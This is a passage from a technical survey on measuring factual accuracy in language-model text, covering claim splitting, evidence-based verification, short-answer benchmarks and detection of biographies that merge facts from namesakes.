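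Separating a condition from a claim causes more problems than separating a date. One worked example in TriQua's prompt is a definition of convex functions. The base triple is that a real-valued function is called convex, and a qualifier adds the condition that a line segment between two points of the graph lies on or above the graph. If a model wrote "below" instead of "above", the definition would be wrong. But if the verifier flagged only the condition, the base triple would still get half the credit, even though on its own it is a general statement about functions that is false and isn't in the text.

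TriQua's instructions to its entailment judges distinguish details that can be dropped from those that must stay. "Alice played for Team B in 2008" entails that Alice played for Team B, so the date can be dropped. A promise to refund customers if they cancel within a week does not entail a refund for everyone, so the condition must stay. An evaluator could apply the same distinction to scoring by giving the core separate credit only when the full statement entails it. Figures that change over time need an additional rule, because the statement about France entails only that its core is true at some time, which is almost uninformative.

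The evidence for partial credit comes from Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, who automatically scored 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that people had labeled for FActScore. The table gives the range of results over five language models. The error is the average difference between the automatic and human scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
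| RefChecker | 0.855–0.905 | 0.085–0.101 |
| VeriScore | 0.878–0.891 | 0.087–0.090 |
| TriQua | 0.892–0.908 | 0.079–0.085 |
| TriQua, each fact scored as a whole | 0.882–0.899 | 0.092–0.101 |

TriQua had the smallest error with every model and missed the human score by about 8 percentage points on average. Its lead over RefChecker was often tiny, at 0.3 points with Qwen3.5-397B, the main model in the study. RefChecker ranked the biographies more accurately with three of the five models. Partial credit made a larger difference. Scoring each fact as a whole, with all its qualifiers, increased TriQua's error by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

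However, the human score is itself a share of atomic facts, so a method that counts small pieces separately will tend to agree with it more closely than one that counts larger claims, whether or not the small pieces deserve credit. The human labels also don't record false connections between facts. TriQua's qualifiers can express a cause or an order of events, so a false "because" could become a separate unit and lower the score. Counting this error would be an improvement, but it would move TriQua's score away from a human score based only on atomic facts.

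### How much context splitters lose

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of context by hand. They took 14 prompts from FactBench, a collection of questions from real users, and sampled answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. SAFE's splitter extracted 451 facts from these answers. Four annotators with research experience in fact-checking each examined all 451, looking for incomplete and missing facts.

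An *incomplete fact* lacks necessary context. For example, SAFE extracted from an answer about gold the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but omitted the condition that demand for gold jewelry disappears. A *missing fact* is a relation between statements that no extracted claim contains. The same answer used the word "making" to link a cause to its effect, and SAFE dropped the link. To find missing facts, a program marked the parts of each answer that matched no extracted fact. Annotators then decided whether each marked part expressed a relation of time or of *contingency*, which includes causes, reasons and conditions.

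One study found that about 57 of 451 extracted facts (12.68%) were incomplete. Of these, 51% omitted a condition, 38% referred to an ambiguous entity and 6% lacked one side of a comparison, as in "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor". The rest had other problems. Each answer had an average of 24.5 extracted facts and 1.24 missing relational facts.

Earlier work on restoring context often focused on ambiguous names, but resolving them would solve well under half of the problem in these answers. The missing facts matter more for compositional errors. About one relation was missing for every twenty facts extracted, which is a small share of all claims but a large loss when counting errors in relations.

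Judging by its averages, the study covered only about 18 answers and a little over 20 missing facts. It may also have inflated the share of incomplete facts, because one highly confident annotator was enough to label a fact incomplete, while missing facts required a majority. The average annotator agreed with the combined labels at a kappa of 0.73 for incomplete facts and 0.69 for missing ones, but these figures overstate agreement because each annotator's votes helped decide the combined labels.

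VeriFact, the method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built on these findings, adds a repair step between splitting and verification:

1. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B) look for incomplete facts among SAFE's claims, using definitions of each subtype, and give a reason for each decision.
2. The same models examine the unmatched stretches of text for relations of time or contingency. A further check removes those that another extracted fact already covers.
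3. A model rewrites each incomplete fact with its missing context and writes a new fact for each missing relation.

A flag from any of the three models triggers a repair. This is necessary because single models agreed poorly with the combined human labels, with an average kappa of 0.33. Together, the models found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing facts that people had identified.

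The drawback is more false alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider these harmless because a fact that was already complete should remain correct after rewriting. That seems optimistic, since a needless rewrite can add details that the text does not contain, as VeriScore sometimes did. The repair step also takes a lot of computation because it sends each answer through several models.

VeriFact did better than SAFE on a second set of 1,168 facts, taken from answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them. The share of incomplete facts fell from 56.7% with SAFE to 22.5% with VeriFact, and missing facts fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. VeriFact's claims covered 87.1% of the facts that people had written for these answers, compared with 77.5% for SAFE. GPT-4o judged this comparison and was also one of the models that made the repairs, which could favor VeriFact. With GPT-4o removed from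 the repair step, however, still only 26.3% of the facts were incomplete. VERIFY, a rival method that extracts fewer and longer claims, had the fewest missing facts, at 0.51 per answer. Longer claims evidently keep more relations, although 43.4% of VERIFY's claims were still incomplete.

Lost context also changes the verdicts. When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% of them received a different verdict from the same verifier. Far fewer facts were supported, and more were contradicted. In these answers, splitting that lost context therefore made the models look more accurate than they were.

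### A more favorable result

Bouchard and colleagues found far fewer problems. Two of them checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses (biographies and descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the response, though 13 (3.2%) were correct but could not be understood without the surrounding text. The model missed only three claims.

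The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Bouchard and colleagues checked whether a reader could interpret each claim without further context, which is difficult if, for example, the claim uses "he" instead of a name. The nearest category in the VeriFact study is the ambiguous entity, which accounts for 38% of the 12.68%, or 4.8% of all extracted facts. This is fairly close to Bouchard and colleagues' 3.2%.

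Most of the remaining difference comes from omitted conditions, which affected about 6.5% of all facts in the VeriFact study. A test of whether a claim is understandable will miss many of these omissions. For example, the claim that gold could drop by 20–50% is understandable, but the answer said so only for a hypothetical case. The faithfulness test might catch such a claim, but biographies and descriptions of mountains contain few conditions to omit. Answers to real users' questions contain more because they often explain, compare and advise.

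The splitters differed too. In their comparison of methods, Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran SAFE on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Bouchard and colleagues told their splitter to write claims that stand alone. The search for missing claims also differed, since only the VeriFact annotators had a program to point them to unmatched words. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 99.8% figure is good evidence for encyclopedic text and a modern splitter. Evaluators of medical or financial advice should check a sample of claims specifically for lost conditions.

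### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes four typical ones: leaving out context, creating ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the original meaning. According to Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, Hu and colleagues also found that splitting can make a strong verifier's verdicts on short claims worse, because mistakes in the extracted claims carry over into the verdicts.

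TriQua's results agree. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested it on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 short but often complex claims with evidence supplied. Each model judged the claims either directly or after splitting them. The table gives overall F1 scores in percent.

| Model | No splitting | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
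| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |

Direct verification was best with all five models. One reason is that a split claim passes only if every part passes. A verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of true parts, independently of one another, would reject 34% of true claims with 8 parts and 69% of those with 23. In the experiment, too, the loss was mainly among supported claims. Qwen3.5-122B accepted 81% of them when judging them directly and 73% when using TriQua.

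Some of the verdicts counted as TriQua's mistakes were probably correct. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger examined 50 cases in which TriQua rejected a claim that both the dataset and direct verification marked as supported. In 23 cases, the claim was flawed, often because it overstated the evidence or got the scope wrong, and TriQua had flagged the flawed part. TriQua was too strict in 20 others, and splitting caused the error in only 4. The gap in the table therefore overstates the harm from splitting. ClearFacts also supplies the evidence, so the test cannot show whether small claims make evidence easier to search for.

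Rigid splitting can do more damage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and looked for evidence for each slot separately. They tested three small open models on four datasets, and the method was less accurate than direct prompting in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest drop was 27.6 points, from 88.7% to 61.1%, for Gemma2-9B on FEVER, a dataset of mostly simple claims.

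Dey and Collomosse then had the models judge the evidence again, against the full claim. This recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations. They conclude that the rigid slots caused the loss, not splitting itself. The recovery suggests that missing context caused much of the loss. But both versions used the same slots, so this comparison alone can't show that a more flexible split would have avoided it.

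Their results also show that, in direct verification, a model can give the right verdict but cite evidence that does not support it. In one case, the cited passage referred to a different date. Dey and Collomosse therefore measured how often the cited evidence entailed the claim when the verdict was "supported". Llama 3.1 8B was 67.4% accurate on DP, a dataset in which each claim comes with several retrieved documents, but its evidence entailed the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. With the six slots, accuracy fell to 51.4% and that share rose to 72.5%.

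Slots have their own weakness when the evidence comes from several documents. One document may support the "who" and another the "when" even though they describe different events. Each slot then looks correct, but the combination is false, much as in the merged biography of Dick Hanley. Dey and Collomosse call this an *aggregation* failure, which is a reason to check the whole claim even after every part has passed.

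### Matching claims to the verifier

The best size for a claim depends partly on the verifier. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split sentences into claims and rewarded it when a separate verifier then reached the right verdict. Before extracting claims, the model makes the sentence self-contained and identifies relations such as cause, time and comparison, so that the claims can preserve them.

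The trained model produced 8.1 claims per text on average and reached an F1 of 71.8% over six test settings. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims and scored 65.5%, while DyDecomp, which splits only when this seems likely to help the verifier, produced 1.7 claims and scored 65.9%. Both very fine and very coarse splitting did worse here, although the comparison with DyDecomp is less certain because it used different models. The step that identifies relations was not enough by itself, since the same prompt without training scored 69.2%, slightly below VeriScore's 69.8%.

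Bouchard and colleagues give an example of a claim that is too small for the method that checks it. The method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of error. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to a question about her profession, but she is also a comedian and a writer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. The original sentence lists her professions together, so it leads to a question with a single full answer. In most of their tests, the method worked better on sentences than on claims, even though sentences are usually harder to check.

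### A rule for when to split

The evaluator should judge a short claim as a whole if its evidence is already available, and split it only if it fails, to find the error. A long answer needs splitting from the start, because a single verdict on 25 facts doesn't show which ones are wrong.

When splitting a sentence, the evaluator should separate a statement only if the sentence entails it. This keeps a condition with its consequence and the two sides of a comparison together. A figure that changes over time should keep its date. If the text joins facts by cause, order or inference, each fact can be a separate claim, but the joined statement must also be a claim. Comparing the claims with the original text will then show whether the splitter has dropped words such as "if", "after" or "because". If a claim fails, the evaluator should check it again against the full sentence before recording an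 error.

For the text about France, this rule gives the same two claims as VeriScore. When the population claim fails, the evaluator can still record that the year is wrong, as TriQua would, without giving credit for an undated population figure.

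## Checking single facts

After the output is split into claims, the verifier checks each one by writing a query, retrieving passages, judging them and recording a label. A mistake at any of these steps can make a true claim look false.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe such a case. A model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*, which is true. FActScore nevertheless rejects the claim:

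1. Query: the extracted claim may read "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which is a poor query because Hackford directed several films. Someone has to put the title back first.
2. Retrieval: FActScore searches a single Wikipedia page, in this case Flaherty's. The director's name is on the film's page.
3. Judgment: nothing on Flaherty's page confirms the claim, so a careful judge cannot accept it.
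4. Label: FActScore has only "supported" and "not supported", so the claim counts as an error.

If the biography had ten claims and the other nine were right, it would score 90% instead of 100%. An annotator assigning an error type might well choose an entity error, as if the model had named the wrong director.

### Contradicted claims and missing evidence

The correct label in step 4 was that the evidence did not settle the claim. This is different from evidence that contradicts a claim, as with the wrong date that PerplexityAI gave for Glover Teixeira's citizenship. If a source doesn't mention what a claim says, that contradicts the claim only if the source is supposed to be complete. For example, someone whose name is missing from the full list of Nobel laureates did not win the prize, but a short biography may leave out a film that its subject worked on.

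A score that pools the two labels depends heavily on where the verifier looks. *FactReasoner* includes a test on answers to 200 history questions from Reddit, with about 22 claims per answer. The same verifier, based on Llama 3.1 70B, checked the same claims against two sources:

| Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10 | 1 | 10 | 45% |
| Google Search | 17 | 1 | 3 | 76% |

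The counts are rounded averages per answer. For the same answers, the score was 31 points higher with Google than with Wikipedia, while the number of contradicted claims stayed at about one per answer. Nearly all the apparent errors in the Wikipedia condition were claims for which the verifier found no evidence. The Google condition also supplied five results per claim instead of three, so the amount of evidence may have mattered as well as its source.

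With three labels, an evaluator can report a range. If $S$ claims are supported, $U$ are undecided and $N$ is the total, and the verdicts are right, the true share of correct claims lies between

$$\frac{S}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{S+U}{N}.$$

For the history answers, the range is roughly 45% to 95% with Wikipedia, and the better evidence from Google narrows it to roughly 76% to 95%. Leaving out the undecided claims would give a single figure, but it would be too high. Invented details usually end up in that group, because people don't write web pages to deny, for example, an award that never existed.

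### Searching the web

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 as an early attempt to check claims against sources beyond Wikipedia. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and writes and runs five Google searches per remaining claim by default. A language model then judges each claim from the search results. This method would probably have found support for the claim about Hackford, but it is slow, taking about 28 minutes per response when the steps run one after another.

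Zhao and colleagues propose BAFE, a two-level method that first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If that check fails, BAFE rewrites the claim and runs a single Google search. It counts the claim as an error if both checks fail. Zhao and colleagues tested BAFE against the majority vote of three annotators, who had full internet access and judged 786 facts from biographies.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
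|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Zhao and colleagues think SAFE did worse, despite its extra searches, because web snippets lack context and repeated searches return duplicates and noise. FActScore's figure is low partly because it checks facts against Wikipedia, while these annotators could use the whole web.

Raw agreement also looks better when most facts are true. In the biographies that GPT-4o wrote for the same study, BAFE found support for 90% to 95% of the claims. On texts like these, a verifier that accepted every claim would agree with people on about nine in ten of them.

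BAFE accepts a claim if either level accepts it, so it rejects fewer true claims than one level alone would, but accepts more false ones. Suppose that each level wrongly rejects 20% of true claims and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, independently of the other. Both levels then reject a true claim only 4% of the time, but at least one accepts a false claim almost 10% of the time. This trade-off is good if most claims are true, but less so if the model makes up a lot of them.

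### Weighing conflicting evidence

FactReasoner uses probabilities to handle retrieved passages that disagree, a case for which SAFE and BAFE have no rule. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each passage starts with a 99% chance, because the method assumes a reliable source. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim.

In the worked example from *FactReasoner*, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If the claim is true, the supporting passage contributes a weight of 0.8 and the contradicting one

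$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.108,$$

where the second term allows for the passage itself being wrong. If the claim is false, the weights are $0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.206$ and 0.9. The probability that the claim is true is therefore

$$P(a) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.108}{0.8 \times 0.108 + 0.206 \times 0.9} \approx 0.32.$$

A third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, which changes the verdict from false to true. If no passage is relevant to a claim, its probability stays at 0.5 and the method labels it undecided.

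On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's prompt on the same model. Its score for a biography differed from the human score by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for FActScore. FActScore's mean score was still close to the human mean (59% against 62%, with FactReasoner at 60%) because many of its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. The human labels record whether Wikipedia supports each fact, so these figures are not comparable with BAFE's.

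The improvement seems to come mainly from sharing evidence between claims. When FactReasoner compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for it, F1 was 0.71, slightly below FActScore's. F1 rose to 0.83 when every claim could use every passage. Adding relations between passages changed nothing, since most of the passages agreed with each other. FActScore's prompt did not include the shared passages, so a simpler verifier might gain as much from them. Sharing also increases the number of comparisons, from 93 to as many as about 2,900 for a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim.

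FactReasoner returns one verdict per atomic fact. It links claims only through the passages they share, so it cannot represent a "because" relation between two claims.

### Short questions as a test of recall

In a long text, it is hard to separate the model's errors from those of the splitter and the verifier. Short questions with one known answer avoid most of this difficulty and are the cleanest measure of how well a model recalls atomic facts. The best-known set is SimpleQA, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced with 4,326 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues reduced it to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and balanced the types of answer. A third of the original questions asked for dates, which penalized models that were especially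 bad at them.

A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The table gives percentages from September 2025 for models without search.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
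| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5. It declined far more questions and gave far fewer wrong answers, but its F1 is only about half of GPT-5's. For someone worried about false statements, the third column is more useful than the last.

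How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when asked without further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the older scores. The new scores measure recall more fairly, but they no longer show whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

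*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test. Its questions have answers that never change or that refer to a stated date, and Wikipedia must support each answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These percentages don't measure how accurate models are in ordinary writing. GPT-4o answered 34% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, but over 90% of the claims in its biographies had support. A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, whereas the benchmark's questions were deliberately chosen to favor ones that GPT-4o and two other models got wrong. Haas and colleagues also report that models score nearly perfectly when they can use tools to look up the answers.

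### Which facts go wrong

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of facts models get wrong in longer texts. They split biographies and other descriptions of Wikipedia subjects into atomic facts, then calculated how often each kind of named item appeared in a false fact. Numbers and dates had the highest rates, but the rates for people and man-made objects were also notable. The measure is rough because it counts every item in a false fact, so a wrong date in a sentence that names a person also counts against the people category.

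From this analysis, Qiu and colleagues derived three patterns of atomic error:

- Misattribution gives one person, organization or place an attribute or event that belongs to another. (If the text mixes two people's facts throughout, the error becomes compositional.)
- Numerical deviation changes a number, date or ratio.
- Detail invention adds something plausible that does not exist.

They used the patterns to build HaluText, a test of whether models can find such errors in a text. Most of it consists of Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, into which language models inserted obvious, moderate or subtle errors. In an obvious case, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985. In a moderate case, an Indian actress becomes Bangladeshi. In a subtle case, a song's run of 29 weeks becomes 28, and the text cites a magazine article that doesn't exist.

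The table shows results in percent on the English texts, without web search. A model that guessed would get about 50% of the verdicts right.

| Model | Right verdict on the text | Finding the false words (F1) | Correcting the errors it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 63.8 |
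| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 23.7 | 21.1 |

Averaged over 14 models, recall was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Subtle errors were unexpectedly easier to detect than moderate ones, possibly because many subtle texts contained an invented detail as well as altered facts, and a model needs to detect only one problem to reject the text.

HaluText also includes descriptions of things that do not exist. A model gets full credit for calling one false and half credit for answering "uncertain". On the English descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 53.4%, against 93.9% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time, and the published figures imply that it called the other 6.8% false. They also imply that neither model accepted any of the descriptions as true, so the gap in recall comes entirely from how often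 each model answered "uncertain" instead of "false".

Models make more errors about rare subjects than common ones, and Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested why in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the fact. They then asked four questions without that context, two in each direction (where Oasis played their first show, and which band first played at that club). They counted a fact as known only if the model got all four right in most of its attempts.

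GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not answer all four questions for about a quarter to a third of them without a reasoning step. For Gemini 3 Pro, popularity made little difference to storage and a large one to recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Stored | Recalled, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the most viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Facts from the least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

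Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Small models, however, often lack the fact altogether. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) likewise finds that scores on obscure facts closely track model size across 93 models. Its explanation is that a model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a student contest, because nobody can work it out from general knowledge.

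Length also affects precision. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. The model seems to run out of facts it can recall reliably and then use less certain ones. Earlier mistakes were not the main reason for the drop, since putting a false birth date into the first sentence lowered the precision of the second by only half a percentage point and did not make the rest of the text less precise.

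### When the verifier is wrong

Claims about rare subjects are also harder to verify, because fewer pages mention those subjects. So an evaluator who counts every unconfirmed claim as false will exaggerate the gap in accuracy between rare and common subjects. Other verifier faults produce other types of error.

A verifier that misses paraphrases produces false contradictions. When *FactReasoner* used a small language model to compare claims from ChatGPT's biographies with passages, it labeled an average of 16 claims per biography as contradicted, about half of the total, and 10 as supported. When it used Llama 3.1 70B on the same claims and passages, it labeled an average of 2 as contradicted and 19 as supported. Human annotators had found 20 supported.

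Strict grading especially inflates the count of numerical errors. SimpleQA's original grader required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure, so it rejected 8,333 United Nations volunteers when the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question, and this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Only about a fifth of the questions had numerical answers, so the gain on those was probably around 10 points. The ranges can also be too wide. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, any answer within 5% counts as correct.

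The reference answer may be unreliable. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

Outdated sources cause another kind of mistake. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collects posts that changed holders between 2010 and 2024, such as heads of government, chief executives and head coaches. If a verifier retrieves a page from before the change, it will mark the current office-holder as wrong, and the result looks like a misattribution. It will also accept a model's outdated answer. The verifier therefore needs both the date of the page and the date the claim refers to.

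A verifier can also judge a claim from memory. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model judged claims better than chance without any evidence, and the right evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points. A verdict from memory can be correct, but it may repeat the error the verifier is supposed to catch, especially if the same model wrote the text. Requiring the verifier to quote the passage that settles the claim makes verdicts from memory easier to spot.

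These faults affect error types unequally, so a single agreement figure for the verifier is not enough. For each type, the evaluator should check a sample of the verifier's verdicts by hand, including both accepted and rejected claims. Numbers need the largest sample because they have the highest measured error rate and because strict graders wrongly reject more claims of this type than of any other.

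## Checking how facts are combined: subject, order and cause

Checking facts one at a time misses errors in how a text combines them, so researchers have built separate methods for detecting when a text merges different entities and when it puts events in the wrong order. Detecting a false claim about cause requires a different check from either of these.

### Do the facts belong to one person?

Chiang and Lee designed D-FActScore for merged biographies like the one of Dick Hanley. It changes FActScore's procedure after the split into atomic facts:

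1. Group the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. Hanley's biography never signals a change of subject, so all its facts form one group.
2. Link each group to the real person whose Wikipedia page supports the most facts in it.
3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

If $\mathcal{A}_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group of facts in the text $y$, and $\mathcal{C}_i^*$ is the page linked to that group, the score is

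$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C}_i^* \text{ supports } a].$$

FActScore accepts a fact if any Wikipedia page supports it. Under D-FActScore, Hanley's biography has to be about one person, either the swimmer or the football figure, so either the date of birth or the date of death must fail.

Another of the biographies is about John Hemming, a British explorer born in Vancouver in 1935. Halfway through, it describes him attending Clapham Grammar School and then taking a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford, but those facts come from the pages of two other people called John Hemming. The text has a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

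Writing about several people is not in itself an error. One model's answer about Joseph F. Smith covers a president of the Latter-day Saints and then a congressman from Pennsylvania, separated clearly enough that a reader can tell they are two people. Each group of facts is checked against the page for the man it describes, and the answer scores 87% on both metrics.

The grouping step has to group facts by the person a reader would think they describe, even if the reader would be wrong. If a model used outside knowledge that there were two Dick Hanleys, it could sort the facts into the correct groups, and every fact would pass despite the paragraph's error. Chiang and Lee therefore told the grouping model, GPT-3.5, to use only the paragraph. On average, its count of distinguishable people differed from the human count by at most 0.1.

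The linking step is lenient because it picks the page that gives the highest score. If every fact in a group is true of at least one of $k$ people, the group scores at least $1/k$. An even mixture of facts about two people scores about 50%. A biography in which one fact in twenty belongs to someone else scores 95%, even if that fact is a death wrongly attributed to the subject.

### What people found in merged biographies

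To test the metric, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, a set they call AmbigBio. On average, each name belongs to 4.6 people or other entries. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the name and asked for a biography. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information to tell the people apart.

Three hired fact-checkers labeled 100 biographies from each of three models. The table shows the average scores in percent, the gap between them, and how many people each text appears to describe compared with how many it actually describes.

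| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader sees | People described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gap is the share of facts that some Wikipedia page supports but the linked page does not. For Llama, 5.2% of the facts had no support on any page, and another 16.4% had support only on a different page, so about three quarters of its failures under D-FActScore came from combining facts wrongly. Tulu had more facts without any support (8.1%) but about half as many with support only on a different page. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts correct, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate.

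Neither score shows this difference by itself. D-FActScore also pools all the facts, so a low value could result from invented facts or from different people being treated as one. To tell which, an evaluator needs both scores or the gap between them.

### Does the ranking really reverse?

Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Anyone choosing between them with a metric that ignores how facts are combined would then have picked the wrong model. But Chiang and Lee also scored the biographies automatically in several ways, and the reversal mostly disappears in those scores. In the last two rows, the prompts for writing the biographies included worked examples with either ambiguous or unambiguous names.

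| Scoring | FActScore, Llama / Tulu | D-FActScore, Llama / Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 100 biographies per model | 94.8 / 91.9 | 78.4 / 83.2 |
| Automatic with GPT-3.5, same biographies | 95.3 / 95.8 | 86.4 / 88.5 |
| Automatic with ChatGPT, same biographies | 96.0 / 96.3 | 87.1 / 88.6 |
| Automatic, 500 names, ambiguous examples | 94.6 / 94.2 | 86.0 / 88.5 |
| Automatic, 500 names, unambiguous examples | 94.3 / 95.2 | 83.2 / 90.2 |

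Tulu has the higher D-FActScore in all five rows, so that result looks solid. The FActScore ranking is unstable. Llama leads clearly only in the human scoring, by 2.9 points over 100 biographies, and a single annotator labeled 90% of them. Where two annotators labeled the same text, they agreed on 74.4% of the labels for Llama's facts and 85.3% for Tulu's, so the lead is weak evidence for ranking Llama first.

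Vicuna-7b, which was scored only automatically, is a better example of a reversal. In both 500-name runs, it had the lowest FActScore of the five models (90.0 and 93.4) but a higher D-FActScore (87.7 and 88.9) than the 13B and 70B versions of Llama.

The automatic scores probably understate merging. On the same 100 biographies, Llama's gap was 8.9 points with the GPT-3.5 pipeline, about half the human figure. For single biographies, the automatic and human D-FActScores correlated at 0.75, which is good enough for comparing models but less suitable for judging one text.

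### Merged, or merely missing from the page?

Checking a group against one page can also reject true facts, as FActScore did with the director of *The Devil's Advocate*.

Amatya and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They checked biography claims against web search results, then checked the same claims using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that writes long answers, and the Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Two training methods also moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking. Ambiguous names were not involved in any of these changes.

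The problem should be smaller in AmbigBio, because the models there wrote from Wikipedia passages, many of them from the linked person's own page. It would be serious for a model writing from memory. Under a stricter, safer rule for that case, a fact counts as merged only if the linked page doesn't support it and a page about a namesake does. Other facts that the linked page doesn't support need a wider search before anyone calls them errors.

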